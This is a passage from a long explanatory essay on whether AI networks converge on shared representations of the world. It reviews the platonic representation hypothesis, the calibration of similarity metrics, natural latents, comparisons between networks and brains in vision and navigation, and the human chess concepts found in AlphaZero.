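| Taxi | Bus, lemon | Bus, sparrow | 1 |
| Bus | Taxi, lemon | Taxi, sparrow | 1 |

Eight of the ten neighbours match, so the score is 0.8. Two unrelated arrangements would score *k*/(*n* − 1) on average, which is 0.5 here, so the score is only 0.3 above chance.

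The comparison of language and image networks reached a score of 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, far above the chance level of about 0.01 for 1,024 items and *k* = 10. Even at the top of the trend, on average fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both networks. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference between the networks.

The score also depends on which items researchers use. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) notes that later studies have mostly not examined the details of the original test. In a collection of about a thousand assorted pictures, the ten nearest neighbours of a sparrow picture may well include any other small animal. Two networks could then share neighbours just because both separate animals from buildings. A collection with hundreds of sparrows would test finer distinctions.

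### Why training might lead to one solution

Huh and colleagues propose three causes of convergence: more tasks, larger models and a bias towards simple solutions.

Each additional task rules out some representations. A network that only has to tell birds from buses can rely on whether the background is sky or road. If it also has to count the birds and name their species, the background is no longer enough. The world-model theorem is similar, since agents with many goals have less freedom in what they encode than agents with one. Predicting text involves many tasks at once, so it should strongly constrain the representations language models learn. Huh and colleagues accept that a special-purpose system might never converge with the others. Their results for CLIP, a network that learns to match pictures with captions, fit this explanation. CLIP resembled language models more than other image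 networks did, but the resemblance decreased after further training on classifying pictures.

The proposed reason that size matters is that a small network may be unable to form the best representation, so different small networks end up with different compromises. A larger network can form more representations, so it is more likely to be able to form the best one. This argument assumes that a single best representation exists, which is a large part of what the hypothesis is supposed to establish.

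Larger networks can also fit the same data in more ways, which by itself would make convergence less likely. But training tends to favour simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues suggest that this bias is stronger in larger networks, which could offset the problem. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) analyses simplified networks, built around purely linear layers, that can end up with perfectly matching representations when trained separately. Most of the solutions that fit the data best don't match in this way, so good performance is not enough to make even these simple networks converge. Something in their training has to favour the shared solution, and a different process, such as natural selection, might not favour it.

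Some of the convergence may also arise because developers copy successful designs from one another, often want their systems to reason as people do, and prefer methods that run well on the available chips. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that these choices could make AI systems alike even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

### Do larger networks only seem more alike?

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that two features of the usual comparisons inflate the scores of larger networks.

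The number of dimensions can inflate similarity scores. Many measures, including the best known, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare the similarities between all pairs of items, including each item's similarity to itself. CKA runs from 0 to 1. In a space with thousands of dimensions, randomly chosen positions are nearly all about equally far apart, so each item is similar to itself and to almost nothing else. Two very wide networks can therefore have nearly the same pattern of similarities even if they are unrelated. Gröger and colleagues prove that, in a simple model with a fixed number of items, CKA approaches 1 as the networks get wider, even if the true similarity is low. Counting shared neighbours largely avoids this problem, because the score expected by chance depends only on the number of items and how many neighbours are counted for each.

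The number of layers can also raise the similarity score. Researchers don't know in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best score. A pair of networks with 12 and 24 layers gives 288 comparisons, and a pair with 24 and 40 layers gives 960. The best of 960 scores will usually be higher than the best of 288, even if all the scores are noise.

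To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the right pictures. They then repeated the whole comparison, including the choice of the best layers, hundreds of times. Only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed a threshold *t*. If the real score is *s*, the calibrated score is

(*s* − *t*)/(1 − *t*),

or zero if *s* is below the threshold. For example, a score of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 becomes about 0.14.

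They applied this to all 204 pairings of 12 language models with 17 image networks. For each measure, they calculated how strongly the score correlated with the language model's capability.

| Measure | What it compares | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | Similarities between all items | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with an older correction for bias | Similarities between all items | 0.65 | −0.01 |
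| Procrustes distance (48 pairs only) | The fit after rotating one arrangement onto the other | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which ten items are nearest | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Most of the trend towards global similarity disappeared, while the trend for near neighbours hardly changed. Even among near neighbours, the distances differed between networks. In the five-item example, the lemon and the canary are neighbours in both networks, but they are 1 apart in one and 4 apart in the other. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, named after Plato's student, that networks converge only on which items are close to each other.

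This result is weaker than it might seem. The calibration mainly removed the increase with capability, and all 204 pairs were still more alike than chance on the global measures too. The paper describes the calibrated CKA scores as showing no systematic increase, but a correlation of 0.45 is not zero. Huh and colleagues had already found only a very weak trend with CKA, which is partly why they chose to count neighbours, and their main result still holds after the calibration.

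### Which items are related, and how far apart they are

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that the earlier comparison varied two things at once. Counting shared neighbours is a local measure that ignores how far away the neighbours are, while CKA is a global measure that depends on numerical similarities. If the two give different results, the reason could be either the scale or the use of exact numbers.

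To separate these, You and colleagues needed a global measure that ignores distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, which connects all the items with the shortest possible total length. One way to build it is to go through all possible links from shortest to longest and keep each one that joins two groups not yet connected. A tree of *n* items always has *n* − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that appear in both networks' trees. In the example, the image network's tree links sparrow to canary, canary to lemon, lemon to taxi and taxi to bus. The language model's tree is the same except that it links taxi to sparrow instead of lemon. Three of the four links match, so the score is 0.75.

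After the same calibration, all 204 pairs shared more links than chance would produce, and larger networks generally shared more. A pair's tree score was also strongly correlated with its shared-neighbour score (rank correlation 0.968). You et al. conclude that networks converge on which items are related at the global scale too.

The tree may be less global than this suggests. It always includes the link between an item and its nearest neighbour, because no other link to that item is shorter. Each link can do this for at most two items, so at least half the links in the tree join nearest neighbours. The two scores are therefore closely related partly because of how the tree is constructed. In the example, all three matching links join nearest neighbours, and the link that differs is the only one connecting the animals and fruit to the vehicles. You and colleagues acknowledge that individual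 links may be short, but argue that the tree is global because it has to connect everything. A separate score for the links between distant groups would be a more convincing test.

They next took distances into account. After rescaling, suppose that a shared link has length *a* in one network and *b* in the other. Instead of counting fully, it counts for

exp(−|ln(*a*/*b*)| / *τ*),

where a smaller *τ* makes the test stricter.

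| *τ* | Credit for a link whose lengths differ by 10% | Neighbour score remaining | Tree score remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 86% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 39% | 39% | 35% |
| 0.01 | Less than 0.01% | 6% | 5% |

The scores had to fall because the formula can only take credit away. The better evidence is that their correlation with network size also weakened. When You and colleagues ignored distances, the average rank correlation between a language model's size and its neighbour score was 0.91, and the one between an image network's size and its tree score was 0.89. At *τ* = 0.1, these were 0.38 and 0.72. At the strictest setting, *τ* = 0.0001, they were 0.29 and −0.17, but that setting gives substantial credit only when two lengths match to about one part in ten thousand, which is a very demanding standard for networks that weren't trained to match.

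Both papers find that image and language networks share more neighbours than chance would produce, that more capable networks share more, and that this trend survives calibration. They also find that the networks' distances match much less well, and that the same pattern holds with videos in place of pictures. A street map and an underground map of one city differ similarly, with the same stations next to each other on both but different distances between them. The papers disagree about whether the shared relationships extend beyond small neighbourhoods.

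They also have the same limits. The 204 pairs reuse 12 language models from three families, so they are not independent tests. Those models date from 2022 and 2023, and the trend might not continue in much more capable systems.

### What the networks might be converging on

A high score shows that two networks have similar arrangements, but not why they have that arrangement. Huh and colleagues suggest that similarity inside a network reflects how often things occur together. The usual measure for this is pointwise mutual information:

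PMI(*a*, *b*) = log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*)*P*(*b*))].

If thunder and lightning each occur in 1% of the minutes in a year, and occur together in 0.5% of them, they coincide 50 times as often as they would if they were unrelated. Their PMI is then the logarithm of 50.

Huh and colleagues study networks that learn to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs chosen at random. They prove that, with enough data and a smooth enough world, the similarity between two representations becomes equal to the PMI plus a constant. If every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and no two events share a picture or a sentence, the PMI is the same for the pictures as for the sentences, so an image network and a language network end up with the same similarities. A test with colours gave roughly this result. An arrangement of colours based on which ones occur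 together in photographs is similar to one based on which colour words occur together in text, and both resemble the way people perceive colours.

This is only one candidate, and *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have reached no consensus on what the representations converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical difficulty called the disjunction problem. Suppose a pattern of activity occurs whenever a network processes a picture of a horse or of a cow on a dark night. The pattern might represent horses, with occasional mistakes, or it might represent "a horse or a dimly lit cow", with no mistakes. Both descriptions fit the same correlations, and finding exactly the same pattern in a second network wouldn't show which is right. Measured similarity between representations therefore doesn't establish that they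 are about the same thing.

### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (2025), by John Wentworth and David Lorell, studies the problem using probability theory. A latent variable, or latent, is something an agent doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Two agents might make identical predictions with different latents. Wentworth and Lorell ask when one agent's latents must still be translatable into the other's.

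Their answer has two conditions, and a latent that satisfies both is a natural latent. Suppose the observations come in two parts, *X*₁ and *X*₂. A latent satisfies mediation if, once it is known, *X*₁ gives no further information about *X*₂. It satisfies redundancy if either part alone is enough to work it out. The paper's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Two well-separated chunks of the gas have the same temperature, so either chunk is enough to work it out. Once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk give no further information about the other.

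The bias of an unfair coin is an even simpler case. Suppose a coin that lands heads 60% of the time is flipped 1,000 times, and the results are split into two halves. Anyone who already knows the bias learns nothing about the second half from the first, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly. It nearly satisfies redundancy, because the 500 flips in either half are enough to estimate it with a typical error of √(0.6 × 0.4/500), or about 0.02. The result of the first flip is not a natural latent, because the second half gives no information about it.

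Suppose one agent thinks in terms of a natural latent *R*, such as the bias, and a second agent uses some other latent *M*, which might have no name in any human language. If both agents predict the same observations with the same probabilities, and *M* satisfies mediation, then *R* must be a function of *M*. When redundancy is exact, the proof is as follows. Given *M*, the two halves are independent, so the value of *R* worked out from one half is independent of the value worked out from the other. But these values are always the same, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it never varies, so *R* is fixed once *M* is fixed.

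If *M* is also a natural latent, the translation works in both directions. One agent may describe the coin by a probability of 0.6 and the other by odds of 3 to 2, but they have the same information. If the second agent's latent also contains extra details, such as the result of the first flip, the translation works in only one direction. Wentworth and Lorell argue that, without further assumptions, natural latents are the only latents for which translation is guaranteed.

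This argument for convergence of representations doesn't depend on how the agents learned or what they are made of. Like the world-model theorem, it concerns only the information that agents carry, not how they use it or what they want.

Redundancy is rarely exact, though. If the coin's bias could only be 0.4 or 0.6, half of the 1,000 flips would point to the wrong value only a few times in a million. If the bias could be anything, the two halves might give 0.59 and 0.62, and neither would determine it. For a latent with a limited number of possible values, the guarantee weakens gradually:

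*H*(*R* | *M*) ≤ *I*(*X*₁; *X*₂ | *M*) + *H*(*R* | *X*₁) + *H*(*R* | *X*₂).

The left side is the uncertainty about *R* that remains for someone who knows *M*. On the right, the first term measures how much the two halves still depend on each other once *M* is known, and the other two are the uncertainty about *R* after seeing each half. When all three are small, the translation is nearly exact. With only ten flips in total, each half would estimate the bias with a typical error of about 0.2, and the theorem would guarantee very little. Many everyday concepts may resemble the ten-flip case more than the thousand-flip case.

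Differing observations are a more serious problem, because the theorem assumes that both agents predict the same things. An agent that learns when each coin flip happened, but not how the coin landed, has no information about the coin's bias and doesn't need a latent that contains it. Image networks and language models often have a milder form of this problem. Huh and colleagues accept that words may never fully convey a total solar eclipse, and that no picture expresses "I believe in the freedom of speech" as easily as a sentence does. Their proof about PMI also fails when pictures and sentences carry different information.

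"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also tested whether missing information lowers the match, by giving language models captions of different lengths for the same pictures. The more detailed the caption, the more closely its representation matched the picture's. Part of the gap between the alignment score of 0.16 and the maximum of 1 is therefore probably due to what short captions leave out. The experiment can't show how much of the gap would remain if both networks had the same information.

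## Do artificial networks come to represent the world as brains do?

Image networks and language networks partly agree on which things are similar, but people designed both kinds and trained them by much the same methods. A brain differs more from either kind of network, since it consists of living cells and learns from the experience of a moving animal instead of a fixed collection of photographs. If brains and networks form the same representations, shared engineering is less likely to be the reason.

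### Predicting brain activity from a network

Researchers usually show the same images or sentences to a network and to a person or monkey, and record the activity in both. They use regression to find the weighted sum of the network's units that best reproduces the response of each neuron or small patch of brain. They fit the weights on some items and test them on the rest. The score is typically the correlation between predicted and actual responses to the test items, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no linear relationship. Brain recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model would score below 1, and it is fairer to compare a model's score with how well one brain predicts another.

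In 2013 and 2014, Daniel Yamins and colleagues applied this method to the inferotemporal (IT) cortex, a region that monkeys and people use to recognise objects. Linsley, Feng and Serre recount in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) that a network trained only to classify objects matched IT neurons better than one trained directly to predict their responses. One would expect this if the task itself favours a certain representation.

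A regression can predict a neuron's responses perfectly from a network's units even when the network encodes the same information differently. Suppose a neuron responds in proportion to an object's height, while one unit in a network responds to height plus width and another to height minus width. Half the sum of the two units equals the height, so the regression fits perfectly on any new image, although no unit in the network measures height alone.

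A network can predict a neuron's responses well while using a different mechanism. Suppose a neuron responds to an object's real size, which the brain works out from cues about distance. A network might instead identify a giraffe and respond strongly because giraffes in its training data were large. It would predict the neuron's response well on ordinary photographs but fail on a photograph of a toy giraffe. Testing on new images doesn't reveal the difference if those images are all ordinary too.

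Networks whose activity varies in many independent ways also have an advantage, because the regression has more ingredients to combine. Researchers measure this variety by the effective dimensionality,

(Σλ)² / Σλ²,

where each λ is the amount of variation along one independent direction. Four directions with equal variation give 4. If one direction has 97% of the variation and three others have 1% each, the result is only 1.06. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, report that three laboratories, working on different brain circuits in different species, found that the fit to brain data rose roughly in line with the logarithm of this number. A network could therefore beat its rivals by having richer activity, without working more like a brain.

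### Dimensions that networks and people share

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, asked which parts of a network's activity match the human brain. They used brain scans of eight adults who had all seen the same 872 photographs. They divided each network's activity into dimensions, independent directions along which its response to pictures varies. They then scored each dimension by how well other networks' activity predicts it (its universality) and how well activity in the human visual cortex predicts it (its brain similarity).

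Most dimensions scored close to zero both on how widely they appeared across networks and on how well they matched the brain. A small number scored highly on both, and very few matched the brain but appeared in only some networks.

| What differed between the networks | Networks | Dimensions | Correlation of universality with brain similarity | Same, allowing for how much each dimension varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
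| Random starting weights | 20 | 36,596 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Design | 19 | 149,743 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Training task | 9 | 43,132 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Random weights, no training | 20 | 9,413 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The last column matters because dimensions with more variation are easier to predict from anything. Allowing for this roughly halves the correlations in the trained networks but doesn't remove them. The high figure for untrained networks is misleading because these correlations compare only rank orders. Even the most universal dimensions of untrained networks were much less similar to the brain than those of trained networks, so training does contribute to the similarity.

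The universal dimensions near the networks' output grouped pictures by content, such as people, animals, food and sports. Chen and Bonner also compared networks and brains by their whole pattern of similarities between pictures. Reducing each trained network to its ten most universal dimensions, or even five, slightly raised its resemblance to brains.

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) found much the same pattern in 162 vision models. Dimensions that recurred across models predicted both the activity of monkey IT neurons and people's similarity judgements better than dimensions specific to one model did. But the model-specific dimensions, which mostly captured lower-level visual properties, contributed just as much to how each model arranged the objects, so a network shares only part of its representation with brains.

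What networks share with the brain is only part of the brain's representation. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports that the brain's response to natural scenes spreads over a vast number of dimensions, many of them shared between people, and that methods limited to the most prominent dimensions miss most of the information. Ten dimensions may be enough to reach the usual similarity score, because that score depends mainly on the largest differences between pictures, but they would not be enough to reproduce what a person sees.

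Chen and Bonner point out that whether a dimension counts as universal depends on which networks are compared. Networks all trained to count red pixels would share a dimension for red pixels, but we would learn little about brains from it. Their own networks were all conventional and trained on natural photographs. In a preliminary comparison, networks trained on different kinds of photographs, such as faces or places, also shared dimensions that matched the brain. This supports convergence, but only among systems that learned from pictures taken by people.

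### Which object is the odd one out?

People also know things about objects that a picture doesn't show, such as that a hammer is a tool. To study this knowledge, researchers often show people three objects, for example a bee, a wasp and a hammer, and ask which is the odd one out. Each answer shows which two seem most alike. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* describes how to obtain equivalent choices from a vision network. The network's activity gives a similarity for each pair, and the object outside the most similar pair is the odd one out.

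In 2025 Changde Du and colleagues used this test on a language model and a multimodal model, which takes pictures and text. They collected 4.7 million choices about 1,854 objects. There are about 1.06 billion possible sets of three objects, so they fitted 66 dimensions that could predict the choices they hadn't collected. Most of the dimensions were easy to interpret, and objects formed groups much like those in people's judgements. The dimensions also matched activity in brain regions that respond to faces, bodies and places.

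The choices alone test a model's ability and only indirectly its representations, because a model that has read a great deal about bees and hammers can pick the odd one out much as it would answer any other question. The match with brain activity is more informative. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) took concepts directly from the internal activity of models trained to predict text, and also found that they predicted people's judgements and aligned with patterns of human brain activity. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* cites several studies in which a language model's representation of a caption matched the brain's response to the captioned picture.

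But text does not supply everything people know about a word. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared people with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 4,442 words. Both models were close to people on matters such as emotion, but less close on how things are sensed or what people do with them. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and its gains were associated with its additional training on images. These are old models, but the result suggests that representations are most alike where systems have had similar information. Much of the likeness may also come from the human writing the models were trained on.

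### More accurate networks became worse models of vision

For several years, networks that were better at recognising objects also matched brains more closely, and even their mistakes became more like people's. Linsley and colleagues found that this trend has since reversed in three separate comparisons, which suggests that recognising objects well does not require a brain-like representation.

On Brain-Score, a public ranking of models by how well they predict brain data, the best match to neurons in monkey inferotemporal (IT) cortex improved as networks became more accurate on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, until accuracy reached about 70%. Networks at that level explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses, and more accurate networks explained less.

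The second comparison used recordings from monkeys looking at different parts of a picture, and hundreds of networks developed over a decade. Of these, 111 recognised objects about as well as people and four did better. The match to the neurons again rose and then fell as accuracy improved. EVA-02, a 2023 network that outperformed people, matched IT neurons no better than a small network from 2019. Among the more accurate networks, neither size, design nor the amount of training data explained which ones matched better.

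For the third comparison, people marked the parts of a picture they considered important for recognising the object. Linsley and colleagues compared these marks with the parts that most influenced each network's decision. The network that agreed best with people captured about half of the variation in their marks, and agreement dropped steeply among more accurate networks. Some of these relied on backgrounds, textures or even watermarks. A watermark can help identify an object if the same website supplied many photographs of one kind of thing.

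These findings are compatible with the shared dimensions, because a network can separate animals from food as a brain does and still differ from it in many details that affect how well it predicts the activity of individual neurons. More capable networks also resemble one another more, as the previous section described, but they may partly be converging on a solution of their own rather than on the brain's.

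Linsley and colleagues trained networks to classify objects while attending to the parts people had marked. This made the networks' decisions more like people's and improved the networks' match to neurons in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex. Training can therefore change how closely the same kind of network resembles people in the way it recognises objects. That counts against the claim that the task has only one solution.

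### Images that only the network recognises

A computer screen can show yellow by mixing red and green light. The mixture is physically different from pure yellow light, but it affects the colour receptors in our eyes in the same way, so we can't tell them apart. Such pairs are called metamers. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues created metamers for artificial networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023).

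The researchers showed a network a photograph and recorded the network's activity at one stage. They then took an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusted its pixels until it produced almost the same activity at that stage. Every later stage depends only on that activity, so the network gave the adjusted image the same label as the photograph. If the network ignores only what people ignore, people should also recognise the object in the adjusted image.

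About 20 people in each experiment sorted the images into 16 categories. They did well with metamers made from a network's early stages, which resembled the original photographs. With metamers from the late stages, their accuracy fell almost to chance for all ten standard vision networks, and many of the images looked like noise. Results were similar for networks trained to recognise spoken words, where people chose from 793 words and many of the late-stage metamers sounded like noise.

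Five of the vision networks had ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th, 11th and 59th on a benchmark for predicting brain activity, so a high rank didn't prevent this failure. Training without labels didn't help, nor did training the networks to rely less on texture. Adversarial training, which trains a network to give the right answer on images with small changes designed to fool it, did help. People recognised these networks' metamers more often, though still far less often than natural images. Linsley and colleagues likewise found that the network whose choice of image features best matched people's had undergone adversarial training.

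Treating noise strangely doesn't stop a network from recognising ordinary photographs, which may be all it ever encounters, but it does count against the claim that the network recognises them as we do. Other networks also tended to fail on the metamers that people couldn't recognise, so much of what a network ignores is peculiar to that network, and the task doesn't require the network to ignore it.

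### Grid cells and the sense of position

The comparison is more specific for navigation, because researchers know what individual neurons encode. In 2005 Torkel Hafting and colleagues described grid cells in the rat's entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus. As the rat moves around a room, each grid cell fires at many locations, arranged in a regular triangular pattern across the floor. Place cells, in the hippocampus, fire at one or a few locations without such a pattern.

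Grid cells support path integration, the ability to track one's position by adding up one's movements. An animal that has walked 3 metres east and then 4 metres north can work out that it is 5 metres from home, even in the dark. *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) reviews evidence that disrupting grid cells impairs this ability.

A repeating code can represent many positions with few cells. In a simplified example, a corridor has 12 positions, numbered 0 to 11. Instead of 12 place cells, an animal could use seven cells in two groups, one of three cells that repeats every three positions and one of four that repeats every four. At position 7, cell 1 is active in the first group and cell 3 in the second (counting from 0), and no other position has this combination. After a step forward, each group moves on by one cell, to cells 2 and 0. Adding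 a group of five would cover 60 positions with 12 cells. Real grid cells also come in groups, called modules, each with a different spacing.

In 2018 Andrea Banino and colleagues, and separately Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei, reported that networks trained to track position had developed units resembling the brain's grid cells. Neither group had programmed grid cells into the networks. Banino and colleagues wrote that the grid-like patterns "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate". If so, evolution and training had produced the same code for tracking position.

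Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), tested this by training more than 11,000 networks in a simulated arena 2.2 metres square. According to the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022), nearly 90% learned to track position with an average error below 10 centimetres. Only about 10% of those successful networks had grid-like activity, even counting networks with a single grid-like unit. The researchers had also focused on settings close to those that had produced grids before, so the rate would presumably be lower for settings chosen without that knowledge.

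The result depended mainly on how the researchers asked the networks to report position. Networks that reported two coordinates, or a distance and an angle, tracked position well without developing grids. So did networks whose outputs each had a simple bump of activity around one location. Grids appeared when each bump also had a trough around it, with a profile such as

*f*(*x*) = *α*₁ exp(−*x*²/2*σ*₁²) − *α*₂ exp(−*x*²/2*σ*₂²),

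where *x* is the distance from the centre and *σ*₂ is larger than *σ*₁. Subtracting the wide bump from the narrow one can cancel long waves, while very short waves contribute little to either bump. Waves of an intermediate length remain, and together they can form a grid. The target therefore already contained a preferred spacing, which the researchers had set by choosing the widths.

Even with this profile, networks rarely developed grids. In the range where theory predicted them, only one of 1,086 runs matched the results of a particular variant of the profile used in earlier studies, and that run failed when repeated twice from different random starts. Real place cells don't have the trough, their firing fields vary in width, and they often fire at several locations. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the outputs this variety, the networks still tracked position but no longer developed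 grids. Almost no network in the study developed grids with more than one spacing.

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022), in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, replied that grids appear exactly when existing theory predicts them. Their longer paper, *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, draws on the same theory and says that networks trained to path integrate develop hexagonal grids if their activity can't be negative. Schaeffer and colleagues answered in 2023 that the theory is really about the training target, since networks with no information about movement can develop grids when trained on the same target. They added that the grids disappeared when they varied the width of the bump from 8 to 20 centimetres, whereas Sorscher and colleagues had tested only 11 to 13.

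Schaeffer and colleagues have the better case on the original claim. Learning to track position is not enough to produce grid cells, and both sides accept that the training target matters. Their results also show that a good fit to neural data can prove little, because networks of this kind had predicted activity in the mouse entorhinal cortex almost as well as activity from other mice did, despite having few grid-like units and only one grid spacing.

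Path integration may still be relevant. Dorrell and Whittington point out that models that encode position efficiently but don't track movement fail to reproduce the modules. Some produce grids in two orientations 30 degrees apart, which experiments haven't found in animals. Adding path integration aligns the grids. They argue that most of the literature now supports a combined explanation, in which grid cells are an efficient and precise code for position that also makes path integration easy, given that neurons can't fire at negative rates and use energy when they fire. Models that combine these conditions can develop several modules. Dorrell and Whittington have proposed one such theory themselves, and they acknowledge that these models still don't fully explain the cells that respond to both grid position and direction of travel.

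The evidence of similar mechanisms is better for models that theorists designed by hand. In the 1990s, theorists proposed that a ring of neurons could track an animal's heading with a bump of activity, which other neurons push around the ring as the animal turns. Researchers later found such a circuit in the fruit fly. Similar models of grid cells predict that cells tuned to a direction of travel connect to grid cells shifted in that direction, and connections estimated from recordings match this pattern. The predictions are impressive, but the models are not examples of convergence, because theorists designed them to explain brains.

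### Where the likeness holds

The answer depends on the brain system as well as the level of comparison.

| Brain system | Abilities | Representations | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object vision | Similar on standard photographs | Broad categories match, but much of the detail differs | Often rely on different features of the image |
| Hearing | Similar for recognising clear speech | Networks predict brain responses fairly well | Networks treat some noise as words |
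| Object concepts | Similar judgements of likeness | Partly match, less so for the senses and movement | These comparisons don't test them |
| Navigation | Most trained networks track position | Grids appear only under additional conditions | Hand-designed circuits match better than most trained networks |

None of these studies compared goals. Unlike a monkey, a network that labels photographs doesn't need food, but comparing the network with the monkey's visual cortex would give the same result if it did.

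Schaeffer and colleagues suggest a reason for the pattern among representations. Any system that finds ripe apples in colour photographs must distinguish round red objects from leaves, so that information should be present in both a brain and a network. But the information can be spread over many units in many ways, and the way a brain does it also depends on its energy supply, its number of neurons, its other uses for the information, and the accidents of its evolution. A network has different limits and a different history, so broad categories should converge much more readily than the responses of single cells, unless the brain and the network also face similar physical constraints.

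## How much of the likeness between AI and people is copied from human data?

People took the photographs that vision networks learn from and usually chose the labels, so a network that separates animals from food may have learned the distinction from us. LLMs depend on people even more, because they learn from human writing and then from human ratings of their answers. A model that explains a joke or guesses what a character believes may resemble us only because it imitates what we wrote. The resemblance would then be inherited, like the hooves that cattle and deer got from a common ancestor, and would tell us little about intelligence in general.

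The objection shows only that the likeness might be copied from human data. Better evidence would come from a system that never saw human examples. If such a system still develops a human concept, something in the problem or the learning process must favour it. If the concept appears only in systems that learned from people, copying is the better explanation.

### Human concepts in a self-taught chess program

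AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays chess, Go and shogi, is the best-known case. It started with the rules and random weights and learned chess entirely by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and gives a probability for each possible move and an expected result. A search procedure uses these outputs to explore possible continuations. Training then adjusts the network to predict the moves that the search ranked highest and the game's result. AlphaZero became stronger than the best human players and the previous generation of chess programs.

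McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, searched this network for human chess concepts. They treated a concept as any rule that turns a position into a number. For example, one concept is 1 if a player has both bishops and 0 otherwise, while mobility is a score for how freely the pieces can move. They took many concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program with evaluation rules written by people, and added 116 of their own.

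For each concept, the researchers trained a probe, a weighted sum of the network's activity that predicts the concept's value. They trained it on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on other positions, repeating this for every layer and at many points in the network's training. The board position determines the value of every concept, so even an untrained network contains the information in some form. A simple probe shows whether training has made that information easy to extract.

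Most concepts were hard to predict until about step 32,000 of a million in training, after which accuracy rose quickly. A longer version of the paper, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), reports that by step 64,000 a probe halfway through the network could account for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move.

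A network might encode a concept without using it, so the researchers also tried to predict AlphaZero's own estimate of who was winning. They used the formula

*v* ≈ tanh(*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *b*),

where each *c* is the value of a concept, each *w* is its weight and *b* is a constant. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 for a certain loss and 1 for a certain win. The weights show roughly how much each concept matters to the estimate at a given point in training.

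| Training steps | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | Material (the total value of each side's pieces) and space first had detectable weight |
| After 8,000 | King safety, threats and mobility became detectable |
| From 32,000 | The weights of these three increased substantially |
| 25,000 to 60,000 | The network came to prefer standard opening moves |
| 128,000 | The values of the pieces were close to those in chess books |

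AlphaZero's representations converged with human ones without human examples. Its training didn't reward it for valuing a queen as people do, but a queen combines the moves of a rook and a bishop, so any player who learns from enough games will find that losing one makes defeat more likely. The rules of chess favour certain piece values, though less strictly than the rules of addition require the answer 85.

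The match was incomplete. Some concepts, particularly ones about pawns, were barely detectable, although the probes may have been too simple to find them. Probes also measure correlation, so they can detect something that merely accompanies a concept. As AlphaZero grew stronger, its network's activity predicted Stockfish's scores for threats better at first and then worse, much as the most accurate vision networks became worse models of the brain.

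### Different routes to the same strength

McGrath and colleagues also compared AlphaZero's training with five centuries of recorded games. They measured how varied White's first move was by its entropy,

−Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the probability of each move. White has 20 possible first moves, so choosing at random gives log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. AlphaZero started there and fell to an average of 2.86 bits, equivalent to about seven equally likely moves. Human play went the other way. Before 1800 the figure was 0.33 bits, because nearly everyone opened by moving the king's pawn two squares, and by the end of the twentieth century it had risen to 1.87 bits, equivalent to nearly four moves.

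I wouldn't make too much of this contrast. McGrath and colleagues had only 135 recorded games from before 1800, and the players were presumably not beginners, whereas AlphaZero's history includes its first random games. AlphaZero's training games also contain deliberate randomness, so every move keeps some chance of being played.

Comparing different training runs is more informative. In the Ruy Lopez, a very old opening, Black has two main third moves that many experts now consider equally good. One is a traditional pawn move. The other, a knight move called the Berlin defence, was long thought slightly worse, until the world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author of the study, advocated it. The study compared four training runs with the same design and rules but different random starts. Two gave the pawn move a probability of 86% and 89%, while the other two gave the knight move 89% and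 93%. McGrath and colleagues conclude that there are multiple paths to chess mastery.

The same system supports both sides of the argument. Every successful chess player has to learn that queens are valuable, but when two moves are about equally good, an accident early in training can determine which one a player prefers. A capable system could therefore resemble us closely in the knowledge that success requires, but hardly at all in its choices between options that are about equally good.

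### Chess concepts that people did not have

A probe can find only the concepts that researchers think to look for. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) instead searched for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack.

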